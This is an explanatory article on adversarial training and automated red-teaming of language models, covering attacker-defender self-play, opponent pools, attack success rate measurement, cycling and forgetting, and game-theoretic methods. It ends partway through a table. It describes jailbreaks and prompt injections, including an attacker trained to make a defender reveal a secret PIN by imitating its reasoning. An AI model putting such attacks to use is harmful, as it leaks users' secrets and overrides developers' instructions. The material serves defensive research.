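# Training AI models against pools of past opponents: adversarial training and red-teaming

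## What goes wrong when a model trains against only its latest attacker

Adversarial training is a method for making an AI model harder to misuse. Developers gather inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave properly on them. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, this search for inputs is called red-teaming. Human testers still do a good deal of it, but their time is expensive, so developers now also train or prompt a second model, the attacker, to search. The defender is the model under attack, which has to resist while still doing its ordinary work.

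A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by rewording the request or making it part of a story. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in text that a model reads, meant to override the model's existing instructions. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call an injection direct when the user types it into the chat, and indirect when it is in a web page, email or other outside text that an AI agent reads during a task.

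A defender must still do ordinary work, because one that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless. An agent can also finish its task and still fall to an attack, for example by completing a purchase but leaking the customer's passcode along the way. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the safe completion rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent finishes its task and the attack fails.

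### How attacker and defender train each other

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. A model produces an output, a judge scores it, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the adversarial version, the attacker receives a goal and writes an attack, and the defender responds. A judge, often a third language model, then rates how badly the defender failed, and that rating determines the rewards for both attacker and defender.

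In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores each response from 1 (the defender refused or steered the conversation somewhere safe) to 5 (the defender did exactly what it should not). The attacker earns (score − 1)/4 and the defender earns (5 − score)/4, so the two rewards always add up to 1. For example, a response with a score of 4 earns the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25.

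Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the same contest as a formula:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[ r(a, d) ]

Here a is the attack, d is the defender's response, r is a score between −1 and 1 that rises with the quality and safety of the response, and E is the average over many rounds. The defender is trained to raise this average and the attacker to lower it. To stop the defender from winning by refusing everything, Liu and colleagues also have the attacker write harmless requests that look harmful. If the defender refuses one, it loses points and the attacker gains them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) prevents blanket refusal by rewarding the defender for helpfulness on benign requests.

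Training takes thousands of small updates, and developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Methods differ in how they order the updates. *Learning to Attack and Defend* alternates between the two sides, training one for a fixed number of steps while the other stays frozen. *MAGIC* (2026) also freezes the attacker while the defender moves towards its best response, the strategy that does best against a given opponent, and then updates the attacker. Liu and colleagues have a single model play both roles. In all three methods, each side practises against the newest version of the other, which is called latest-only training.

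Training against the latest attacker makes sense because an attacker trained once against a fixed defender becomes outdated as soon as the defender improves. Liu and colleagues also argue that attackers and defenders trained in isolation overfit to each other's flaws. Updating both sides keeps the attacks current, but it also means that the reward at any moment depends on only one opponent and doesn't reflect what the defender could do a thousand steps earlier.

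### What an attack success rate counts

Attack success rate (ASR), the standard measure in this field, can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt works. Wallace and colleagues use the per-case version, as do Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, which also shows how much the two can differ. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works on 1% of attempts therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack itself has not improved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case in which one attack is scored on a single try and another on the best of 392, and likens this to comparing two-year survival under a treatment with three-year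 survival without it.

The judge matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a little-used language, using 50 requests and three models. The measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a language model that graded whether the response gave specific and convincing help. For one of the three models, the researchers reviewed 50 responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

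They also sent each of the 50 requests, unaltered by any attack, to one model 100 times. The stricter judge still found at least one unsafe response for half of the requests. So a single refusal is weak evidence that a defender resists anything, and a success rate means little without knowing the number of attempts and which judge scored them.

### A small invented example

In this example, there are three attacks, and the defender can adopt one of four defences. Specialist 1 is good against attack 1 but very weak against attack 2, specialist 2 is good against attack 2 but very weak against attack 3, and specialist 3 is good against attack 3 but very weak against attack 1. The generalist is mediocre against all three. The table gives invented numbers for the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt.

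| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Specialist 2 | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Specialist 3 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Generalist | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The generalist is the best of the four overall. Its average and worst case across the attacks are both 30%, while each specialist has an average of 50% and a worst case of 90%.

Suppose the two sides take turns, each choosing its best response to the other's current choice, and the attacker starts with attack 1. The defender picks specialist 1, which lets attack 1 through 10% of the time, compared with 50% for specialist 2, 90% for specialist 3 and 30% for the generalist. The attacker then switches to attack 2, which succeeds against specialist 1 90% of the time. Facing only attack 2, the defender picks specialist 2, which cuts the rate to 10%, over the generalist, which would cut it only to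 30%. The attacker switches to attack 3, which succeeds against specialist 2 90% of the time, and the defender responds with specialist 3, which cuts the rate to 10%. But attack 1 succeeds against specialist 3 90% of the time, so the attacker returns to attack 1 and the defender returns to specialist 1. After three rounds of training, both sides are back where they started.

The defender never adopts the generalist, however long it trains, because some specialist always does better against any single attack, with a score of 10%. The generalist has an advantage only when the defender is scored against more than one attack at the same time.

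The run also produces misleading numbers. A developer who measured the ASR after each defender update would get 10% every time and could easily conclude that the defender was very robust. If the developer then released the current specialist, an outsider who could try all three attacks would soon find the one that works 90% of the time.

How much of this carries over to real models is an open question. The answer depends largely on the table's assumption that no defence is good against all three attacks, so learning to stop one means getting worse at stopping another. A large language model may have room for all three skills. Even then, latest-only training would not reward it for keeping the old ones, because a defence that held every attack to 10% would score the same against the current attack as the specialist. Whether the old skills survive would then depend on the side effects of later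 training updates, which have to be measured by experiment.

### Cycling, forgetting and overfitting

Cycling, forgetting and overfitting to one opponent all occur in the example, but they are different failures, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

Cycling means that the attacker and defender together return to earlier strategies without lasting improvement. It requires a rock-paper-scissors pattern in the results, where no strategy beats all the others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that many real games combine such cycles with ordinary differences in strength. The paper pictures a game as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of cycles at each level of strength.

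*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest count of cycles in these sources. The researchers had a language model evolve small programs for Core War, a game in which programs share the memory of a simulated computer and each tries to crash the others. Every round produced a new champion. The researchers counted a cycle whenever champion a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a. When each new program trained against up to ten earlier champions instead of only the last one, the number of cycles fell by 77%.

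That effect is large, but cycling did not stop the programs from improving. Even in the runs that used only the latest champion, they became better on average against human-written opponents they had never met. Each round's search in those runs still started from all the earlier champions, so some memory of the past remained. Core War is also very different from safety training, and the evidence for language models is thinner. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its red-teaming game has the spinning-top shape. That would make cycling possible, but it doesn't show that any particular training run goes in circles.

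Forgetting is a defender's loss of resistance to an attack that it once resisted. It can happen even if the attacker never returns to that attack. The loss can then be missing from the training figures, because nobody tries the old attack during training any more, and the people who try it later will be outsiders. Wang and colleagues identify forgetting as a risk of continuous self-play and design their method to address it.

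Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, turn forgetting into a number. They take the attacks that got through at some earlier step t₀, replay them against the defender at a later step t, and average the change in each attack's success rate:

F(t₀, t) = average of [ ASR at t − ASR at t₀ ]

A defender has forgotten an attack when F exceeds a chosen tolerance. To capture forgetting in the sense used here, F needs a baseline, t₀, measured after the defender has learned to stop the attack. In the invented example, if t₀ falls just after the defender adopts specialist 1, attack 1 succeeds 10% of the time at t₀ and 90% of the time two rounds later, against specialist 3, so F is 80 percentage points. If t₀ falls just before the switch, attack 1 still succeeds 90% of the time against specialist 3. No later rate can be higher, so F never rises above zero, even though the defender learns to stop the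 attack and then loses that ability.

Overfitting to one opponent means that a model does well against the opponent it trained with and badly against others. It can happen without forgetting or cycling, because it doesn't require any earlier opponents. Kumar and colleagues show this in a separate experiment with 294 human-written Core War programs. They evolved a specialist against each program in a single round of training, so no specialist had an earlier opponent to forget. Together, the specialists could defeat or tie 96.3% of the human programs, but a single specialist could defeat or tie only 27.9% on average.

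Attackers also overfit. Wallace and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained with. In a related failure called mode collapse, the attacker narrows to one or a few kinds of attack, so the defender practices against only a small part of what it may face.

Yu and colleagues tested attackers trained with the MAGIC method on 600 harmful requests against four defenders the attackers had never met. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 33.46% for the same kind of attacker without training, 43.88% after 150 training steps and 14.33% after 300. The attacker from step 300 also did worse than the untrained one against MAGIC's own defender, with an ASR of 3.83% compared with 10.50%. An overfitted attacker should still do well against its own opponent, so this looks more like an attacker stuck on a few tricks that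 no longer work, which is also how Yu and colleagues interpret it. They are comparing a rival method with their own, so independent replication would be useful.

In a real run, these failures probably make each other worse. Yu and colleagues describe a loop in which a narrow attacker trains a narrow defender, which then pushes the attacker back towards the same few attacks. Still, replaying old attacks could completely fix forgetting without helping a defender that has overfitted to the family of attacks its one attacker can produce.

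### What an opponent pool is

An opponent pool stores past opponents, or their attacks, for use in training. The defender trains against a mixture of new and old attackers instead of only the newest, so its reward depends on how it does against all of them. In the invented example, this would give the generalist a chance, because its 30% average beats the specialists' 50% when the three attacks come in equal shares.

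A pool is also meant to make training more stable. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), which concerns game characters, not language models, points out that when a model trains against a copy of itself, the opponent changes with every update. A checkpoint drawn from a pool stays fixed for the length of a game.

The idea comes from game-playing programs that train against themselves or their own earlier versions, a method called self-play. Kumar and colleagues list checkers, backgammon, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 among its successes. Researchers later applied the idea to language-model safety training, and in 2023 Ma and colleagues were among the first to train populations of attackers and defenders against each other.

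Researchers use the word "pool" for different things. Some keep whole models, saved as past checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues do this for both roles, so that old attackers keep testing the current defender and old defenders give the current attacker more varied behaviour to work against. An old attacker can still write new attacks and adapt them to the situation, but it has to be stored and takes compute to run.

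Others keep only the text of the attacks. Wang and colleagues store the attacks that their defender failed to refuse and replay them until it handles them. Yu and colleagues also store successful attacks and keep a running estimate of how dangerous each one still is. The training recipe in *AdvSim2Real* (2026), for agents that browse the web, sets the defender's practice at half fresh attacks, a quarter historical attacks and a quarter tasks with no attack. Replaying stored text takes little compute, but the text cannot adapt, so a defender may learn to recognise the particular wording and remain vulnerable to the same trick in other words.

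Training against several opponents at once is a different remedy from training against past ones, although the two are often grouped together. GPT-Red, for instance, trained against a varied group of defenders to keep it from specializing in the quirks of any single one. This directly counters overfitting, but it doesn't prevent forgetting unless somebody also saves the opponents' old checkpoints or attacks, because opponents that keep learning can all drift away from their earlier behaviour.

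## How to tell whether training is going in circles

The training curve, which plots the attack success rate (ASR) of the current attacker against the current defender, can look the same whether the two models are improving or cycling. The ASR rises when the attacker finds a new attack and falls when the defender learns to stop it, but it also rises and falls when the models are only returning to old attacks and old defences. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because the models could be improving at the same speed or could both have stopped learning.

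The curve doesn't show how each model would do against opponents from other points in the run. To find out, a developer can save checkpoints of both models at regular intervals and test every saved attacker against every saved defender, using the same test cases, number of attempts and judge each time. The results form a cross-play table.

### Two runs with the same training curve

The tables below give invented ASRs per attempt for two training runs. A1 to A4 are the saved attackers and D1 to D4 the saved defenders, from oldest to newest. In the first run, both sides improve steadily:

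| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| A2 | 65% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| A3 | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| A4 | 95% | 80% | 65% | 50% |

In the second run, they cycle:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| A2 | 65% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| A3 | 50% | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| A4 | 35% | 50% | 65% | 50% |

Training starts with A1 against D1. The attacker then improves to A2, the defender responds with D2, and so on until A4 faces D4. In both runs the training curve goes 50%, 65%, 50%, 65%, 50%, 65%, 50%, so nobody could tell the runs apart from the curve alone.

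The two runs differ in the corners, where the newest models face the oldest. In the first run, A4 succeeds against D1 95% of the time, and A1 succeeds against D4 5% of the time. In the second, A4 succeeds against D1 only 35% of the time, less often than A1 does, and A1 succeeds against D4 65% of the time, more often than any other attacker does.

To check for forgetting, a developer can first read down the newest defender's column. If the defender has kept its resistance while the attackers improved, the rates should rise from top to bottom, as they do under D4 in the first table. Under D4 in the second table, the highest rate is at the top, in A1's row. That alone could mean no defender ever learned to stop A1, so the developer also has to read across that row. D2 held A1 to 35%, so the defender once had more resistance to A1 and then lost it. With D2 as the baseline, Yu and colleagues'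 forgetting measure F is 30 percentage points.

*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) made a table like this for generative adversarial networks, in which one model makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper describes a tournament between 20 checkpoints from a single training run, where win rates tracked progress about as well as a separate score from an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues also use cross-play to examine CoER.

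The main drawback is the amount of testing, because the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. Twenty attackers and twenty defenders make 400 pairings, or 40,000 attempts at 100 attempts each. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* reduces the number of pairings by leaving out those between checkpoints from distant points in training. That may be fine for tracking overall progress, but it works badly for finding cycles. The two invented tables are identical in the ten cells on or next to the diagonal, and all the evidence of cycling is in the other six. A developer on a tight budget would do better to test fewer checkpoints, spread across the whole run, and play all of them against each other.

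### Separating strength from cycles

A four-by-four table is easy to read by eye, but a noisy one with 400 cells is much harder. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows how to split such a table into one part due to overall strength and another due to cycles. The method is for symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same set of strategies.

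Let φ(v, w) be the score of strategy v against strategy w, for example v's win rate minus 50%. One player's gain is the other's loss, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). The rating of v is its average score against all the strategies, including itself:

f(v) = average over w of φ(v, w)

If only strength mattered, the difference in ratings would predict every result. Whatever it fails to predict is the cyclic part, c:

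φ(v, w) = [ f(v) − f(w) ] + c(v, w)

For any strategy v, c averages to zero across all opponents, so a strategy that does better than its rating predicts against some opponents must do worse than predicted against others. In rock-paper-scissors, every rating is zero and c alone determines the results.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models to match human preferences, proves that only one such split exists. If another rating g also leaves a remainder that averages to zero, then averaging both sides of the equation over all opponents gives f(v) = g(v) − (the average of g). So g differs from f only by a constant, which cancels out when one rating is subtracted from another.

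*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) discusses a real cycle among three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo using its value network (V), another using its policy network (P), and a program called Zen. V beat P in 70% of games, P beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat V in 60%. The formula above gives ratings of about +3 points for V, +10 for P and −13 for Zen. These ratings correctly put P ahead of Zen, but wrongly put P ahead of V and V ahead of Zen. The cyclic part is about 27 points in each pairing, enough to reverse the predicted winner in two of the three.

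Czarnecki and colleagues also measure cycles with a method they call Nash clustering. They find a mixture of strategies that no single strategy beats on average, and the strategies in that mixture form the first cluster. They then remove those strategies and repeat the process with the rest. If strength alone decides the game, each cluster contains one strategy. A large cluster means that several strategies of similar strength beat one another in circles.

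In the real games tested, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength and shrank towards the top. If language-model red-teaming follows the same pattern, as Ma and colleagues report, cycles among early checkpoints in a cross-play table may fade as both models get stronger, so they are not a good reason to abandon a run.

### When attacker and defender are different roles

An attacker and a defender don't choose from the same set of strategies, so the method above doesn't apply directly. Balduzzi and colleagues leave such games out, giving the example of generative adversarial networks, where it would be meaningless to put one model's weights into the other's role. Similarly, attacker A1 can't play against attacker A2, so "A1 beats A2, A2 beats A3, A3 beats A1" has no meaning.

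*Re-evaluating Evaluation* offers a way round this. It splits a table of AI agents and test tasks into each agent's average skill, each task's average difficulty and a remainder. The same arithmetic works if the attackers take the place of the agents and the defenders take the place of the tasks. If S(i, j) is the ASR of attacker i against defender j, then

S(i, j) = m + a(i) − d(j) + c(i, j)

Here m is the average of the whole table, a(i) is how far attacker i's row average lies above m, d(j) is how far defender j's column average lies below m, and c(i, j) is the remainder.

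In the table of steady progress, m is 50%. The attackers' strengths are −22.5, −7.5, +7.5 and +22.5 points, and so are the defenders'. For A4 against D1, the formula gives 50 + 22.5 + 22.5 = 95%, which matches the table, and the remainder is zero in every cell. In the cycling table, every row and column averages 50%, so all the strengths are zero and the remainder accounts for all the differences between cells. A developer can summarize this in one number by dividing the sum of c² over all cells by the sum of (S − m)² over all cells. The result is 0 for the first table and 1 for the second. Real runs will usually fall in between.

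When attacker and defender are separate roles, a remainder doesn't always mean a cycle. It means only that some results depend on the particular pairing. A defender that has forgotten a single old attack also leaves a remainder, even if the attackers improve throughout the run. Cycling also takes fewer strategies than in a symmetric game. Two attacks and two defences are enough if each defence stops a different attack and fails against the other.

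A remainder can also come from noise, or from the fact that ASRs can't go below 0% or above 100%. With 100 independent attempts per cell and an ASR near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points, so a remainder of that size could easily be chance. An attacker that already succeeds 95% of the time can't gain another 15 points. For games between agents, *Re-evaluating Evaluation* replaces the win rate p with its log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A developer could do the same with ASRs, although a cell at exactly 0% or 100% would need a small correction first because its log odds are infinite.

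Another option is to make the game symmetric by having each side play both roles, as Czarnecki and colleagues do for games with a first and a second player. In red-teaming, the attacker and defender saved at the same moment would form a team. Team i's score against team j is then S(i, j) − S(j, i), the success rate of its attacker minus that of the other team's attacker. In the cycling table, teams 2, 3 and 4 each beat the team before them by 65 − 35 = 30 points, and team 1 beats team 4 by the same margin. In the table of steady progress, the later team always wins.

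The team score is good for finding cycles but bad for finding forgetting, because it combines the two roles and a large improvement in the attacker can hide a loss in the defender. A developer who cares mainly about the defender, the model that will be released, should score the two roles separately.

### A proof that alternating training can fail to settle

The strongest theoretical evidence that adversarial training can go in circles concerns linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) study them in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. The classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and assigns the input to one of two classes depending on whether the total is positive or negative. The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε.

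The proof assumes that the features are independent of each other within each class and that each feature has opposite averages in the two classes, μ in one and −μ in the other. It also assumes that in every round the attacker makes the most damaging shift against the current weights. The defender then finds the weights that minimize the loss of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on the shifted data, with a penalty on large weights.

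The cycling comes from features whose average is smaller than the attacker's shift, ε. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and ε is 0.02. If the defender gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker subtracts 0.02 and the average becomes −0.01. The feature now points to the wrong class, so the defender's best response is a negative weight. The attacker then adds 0.02, which moves the average to 0.03, and the defender goes back to a positive weight. The weight keeps changing sign as long as each side keeps making its best response.

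This flipping could still die out if the weights shrank to zero. To rule that out, Balcan and colleagues assume that the data has one feature that the attacker can't overturn but that gives the right answer only some of the time. They also assume a large number of weak features, each with an average below half of ε and a bounded variance, and a large enough penalty on large weights. They prove that under these conditions the defender's weights never converge.

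The game still has a good solution at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all the weak features. Balcan and colleagues can find this classifier by training the defender against the attacker's best response to each set of weights it considers, instead of against the attack from the previous round. This is possible because a simple formula gives the best attack on a linear classifier, whereas no such formula exists for attacks on a language model.

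In experiments on simulated data with 2,000 weak features, alternating training produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on normal inputs and 0% accurate under attack. The other method's classifier was 70% accurate on both, which is how often the one reliable feature was correct. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, the classifier from alternating training was about 20% accurate under attack after ten rounds, compared with about 80% for the other method.

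It is much less certain whether any of this applies to language models. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not find the exact best response in each round, and one of their results suggests that this matters a lot. In the main image experiment, the defender took five small update steps per round. When they cut this to one, the two methods did about equally well under attack. The accuracy of alternating training fell by about 10 points with a second step and by almost 20 with a third. The damage seems to come from letting the defender adapt too fully to one attack before the attacker moves again. If so, a method like MAGIC, which moves the defender towards its best response while the attacker stays frozen, might be more likely to cycle than one that updates both sides in small steps. This is a guess based on results from a linear classifier, but a developer could check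 it with a cross-play table for each method.

In the proof, the weights on the weak features change sign every round, so someone who saved the model every second round would find the same signs each time and could conclude that training had settled. Saving checkpoints at irregular intervals would avoid this.

### What GPT-Red's checkpoints show

Evidence from language models is more encouraging, at least for the attacker. Wallace and colleagues did smaller controlled experiments before the full GPT-Red run, which used many defenders. The attacker had to get the defender to break a higher-priority instruction, such as an order to keep a PIN secret. The attacker started as an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without refusing, and the defender started as a smaller model from the GPT-5 series.

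The attacker's success rate dipped repeatedly during training. Wallace and colleagues link the dips to moments when the defender learned to stop the current strategy, after which the attacker moved on to another. They call these dynamics healthy, but the dips alone are weak evidence, because a run that was going in circles would have them too. The change in the kinds of attack also supports their view. Simple attempts to override the system's instructions came early, while more complex ones, such as text imitating the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later.

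The cross-play results are much better evidence. Wallace and colleagues tested saved attackers against earlier and later defenders and found that later attackers were "nearly monotonically better at breaking all defender checkpoints". If an attacker had returned to an old strategy, its success rates would have returned to roughly their old levels, so a large cycle among the saved attackers is unlikely. The results are also good evidence that the attacker did not lose its ability to break older defenders. However, they cover only one instruction-hierarchy task, and "nearly" allows for small reversals.

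The GPT-Red experiment doesn't rule out forgetting by the defender. Wallace and colleagues discuss only the attackers' progress, which shows up down each column, where different attackers face the same defender. The defender's forgetting would show up along a row, where the same attacker faces successive defenders. For example, an early attacker might succeed 10% of the time against a defender from the middle of the run and 40% against the final one, while a late attacker succeeds 60% of the time against the middle defender and 50% against the final one. The late attacker is better against both defenders, as in the GPT-Red experiment. The final defender is also better than the middle one against the late attacker, which is what training rewards. But it is worse against the early attacker, whose success rate has risen by 30 percentage points.

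Wallace and colleagues also measured the defender's robustness to direct prompt injections held out from training. It climbed fairly steadily over the run and ended higher than when the defender trained against attackers that were only prompted and never updated. A large cycle in the defender's overall ability is therefore unlikely, since it would have made robustness fall at some point. But the measure is an average, which can improve even while resistance to one kind of attack gets much worse. If the attack success rate falls from 40% to 20% for nine kinds of attack and rises from 10% to 60% for a tenth, the average still falls from 37% to 24%.

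Cross-play tables also have an unavoidable limit. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a strategy that looks inferior may be part of a cycle that the table only partly covers. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was simply better. Similarly, a saved attacker that looks obsolete may still beat a defence that training hasn't produced yet, which is one reason to keep it.

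A developer can use saved checkpoints to check the defender for forgetting, without any new training. For each early attacker, the developer finds the saved defender that resisted it best, then compares the attack success rate against that defender with the rate against the final one. The lowest of several noisy rates tends to be low partly by luck, so this comparison exaggerates forgetting. The developer should rerun both pairings with new attempts before trusting the gap.

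## What training against a mixture of past opponents guarantees

A cross-play table can show that a defender has forgotten an old attack, but only afterward. Developers try to prevent forgetting by scoring the defender against a pool of many opponents at once. Mathematicians began studying this kind of training around 1950 as a way of solving games, and proved guarantees for several versions of it. Those guarantees mostly cover a mixture of defenders, whereas a developer usually releases only the last one. The guarantees also assume that each side can find its best response.

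### The generalist and the fourth attack

In the invented example, training against only the latest attack kept cycling because some specialist always did best against that attack. Suppose the developer instead stores all three attacks and trains the defender against an even mixture of them. The generalist's average attack success rate (ASR) of 30% is lower than the specialists' 50%, so the generalist is now the best response and the defender adopts it.

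Training against the pool has solved what game theorists call the restricted game, in which each side may use only the strategies found so far. The value of this game, meaning the ASR when both sides play as well as they can, is 30%. The attacker can't get more because the generalist limits every stored attack to 30%, and the defender can't allow less because the even mixture succeeds at least 30% of the time against every defence.

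Now add a fourth attack that works badly against specialists and very well against the generalist:

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Specialist 2 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Specialist 3 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Generalist | 30% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Attackers had no reason to find attack 4 while the defender was a specialist, because it worked 20% of the time and another attack worked 90% of the time. Attack 4 became the best attack only once the defender adopted the generalist strategy, which training against the pool had taught it to do.

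To find the value of the full game, let the attacker use attack 4 with probability q and split the rest evenly among the other three. The ASR is then

- against any specialist: 50(1 − q) + 20q = 50 − 30q
- against the generalist: 30(1 − q) + 80q = 30 + 50q

The defender will choose whichever is lower, so the attacker does best by making the two equal. Both are 42.5% at q = 1/4.

The defender can do the same calculation. If it plays the generalist with probability p and otherwise picks a specialist at random, the ASR is

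- for attacks 1 to 3: 30p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 20p
- for attack 4: 80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p

These are equal at p = 3/8, where both are again 42.5%. The attacker can guarantee itself 42.5% and the defender can hold it to that, so 42.5% is the value of the full game.

A defender's exploitability is how much worse it does against a best-responding attacker than the game's value. In the full game, the generalist's exploitability is 80 − 42.5 = 37.5 percentage points, each specialist's is 47.5, and the mixture's is zero. In the restricted game, the generalist's exploitability was zero, so it would have looked optimal to a developer who measured it only against the pool.

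The average attack success rate (ASR) over the pool limits the ASR of each attack in it, but only loosely. If an attack makes up a share w of the mixture and the defender's average ASR over the mixture is m, that attack's ASR can't exceed m/w, because a higher rate would by itself push the average above m. With 20 stored attacks in equal shares and an average of 1%, one of them could still succeed 20% of the time. The average doesn't limit the ASR of attacks outside the pool.

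### Fictitious play

Fictitious play is the oldest method of training against past opponents. George Brown proposed it in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951. In every round, each side chooses its best response to the mixture of the other side's past moves, with every round counting equally. For red-teaming, that would mean training each new defender against all past attackers in equal shares, and each new attacker against all past defenders.

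Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this finds the value of the game. Let U be the highest ASR that any single attack achieves against the mixture of all defenders played so far. Let L be the lowest ASR that any single defence allows against the mixture of all attackers played so far. If v is the value of the game, then after every round

L ≤ v ≤ U

and both L and U approach v as the number of rounds grows. The gap between U and v is the exploitability of the defender mixture, so that exploitability shrinks towards zero.

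The proof requires two players, a finite list of strategies for each, and an exact best response in every round. It also requires a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Without this condition, even the averages may never settle, as in a three-by-three game by Lloyd Shapley that Berger (2007) cites in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. Language-model training often breaks the condition slightly, for example by giving one side a bonus for correct formatting.

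Berger also points out that Brown had the two sides take turns, while nearly all later work has them move at the same time. Robinson's proof covers both versions, and she noted that taking turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

The table below shows fictitious play on the invented game. The sides take turns, and the attacker starts with attack 1. Ties go to the lowest-numbered strategy, and the generalist ranks last.

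| Rounds played | L | U | Latest defender | Its worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | Specialist 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 30% | 56% | Generalist | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 52% | Specialist 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 42.5% | 46% | Specialist 1 | 90% |

The attacker first uses attack 4 in round 6, after the defender has played the generalist three times in a row. By round 20 it has used each attack five times, which is exactly its equilibrium mixture. The defender has played the generalist six times and the specialists four, five and five times, and no attack succeeds against that mixture more than 46% of the time.

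Twenty rounds is far below the upper limit derived by following Robinson's proof, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ rounds for this four-by-four game with a tolerance of 5 percentage points between L and U. So the theorem shows that the averages converge but doesn't help in planning how long to train.

### The average defender and the last one

If a developer stopped after round 20 and released the latest defender, it would be specialist 1, which attack 2 beats 90% of the time. Training for longer wouldn't help, because every round ends with one of the four defences, and each of them has an attack that beats it at least 80% of the time.

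Berger explains that if the choices in fictitious play converge, they must stay constant from some round on and form an equilibrium in which each side uses one fixed strategy. The invented game has no such equilibrium, so the choices, including the latest defender, keep changing forever and only the averages converge.

The last defender does have one guarantee, on its average ASR against the pool of past attackers. Because it is the best response to that pool, this average is L, which never exceeds the value of the game. In round 20 the average is 42.5%, far below specialist 1's worst-case ASR.

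The developer could instead release the average by keeping all the saved defenders and drawing one at random for each conversation, but this takes storage, and the guarantee covers only a single attempt. If each attempt meets a newly drawn defender and succeeds 42.5% of the time, an attacker who tries three times has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. If each user always meets the same defender, a patient attacker can work out which one it is.

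A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a single model could play the whole mixture. Ordinary training doesn't favour this, because against any fixed mixture of attackers some single defence does at least as well as every random combination. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) describes an adapted version of fictitious play in which the strategies used in each round also converge to equilibrium, for games where the ordinary version converges on average. In the invented game, the defender would still end up randomizing between all four defences.

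A real defender released at the end of pool training could do better than specialist 1, since a large model may have enough capacity to resist all four attacks, but Robinson's theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives a useless early attacker the same weight as a dangerous recent one. Double oracle chooses the weights by solving the restricted game. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed it for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places sensors to watch it. An oracle here is a procedure that returns the best response to any mixture. Applied to attackers and defenders, each round has three steps:

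1. Solve the restricted game, which gives an equilibrium mixture of the defences found so far and one of the attacks found so far.
2. Search the full game for the best attack against that defender mixture and the best defence against that attacker mixture.
3. Add both to the restricted game, and stop if neither is new.

The second step also bounds the full game's value. The ASR of the best attack against the defender mixture is an upper bound, and the ASR of the attacker mixture against the best defence is a lower bound. The defender mixture's exploitability is at most the gap between them, so a developer can stop once the gap is small enough.

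McMahan and colleagues prove that double oracle converges to an equilibrium of the full game. The list of strategies is finite, so eventually a round adds no new ones. In that round, both sides' best responses are already in the restricted game, so the two bounds are equal and neither side can improve. Unlike fictitious play, double oracle reaches an exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, although that equilibrium is still a mixture.

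Double oracle takes six rounds on the invented game when it starts from specialist 1 and attack 1. In round 4, several attacker mixtures are equally good, and the table uses the one with equal weights.

| Round | Value of restricted game | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% | Attack 2 |
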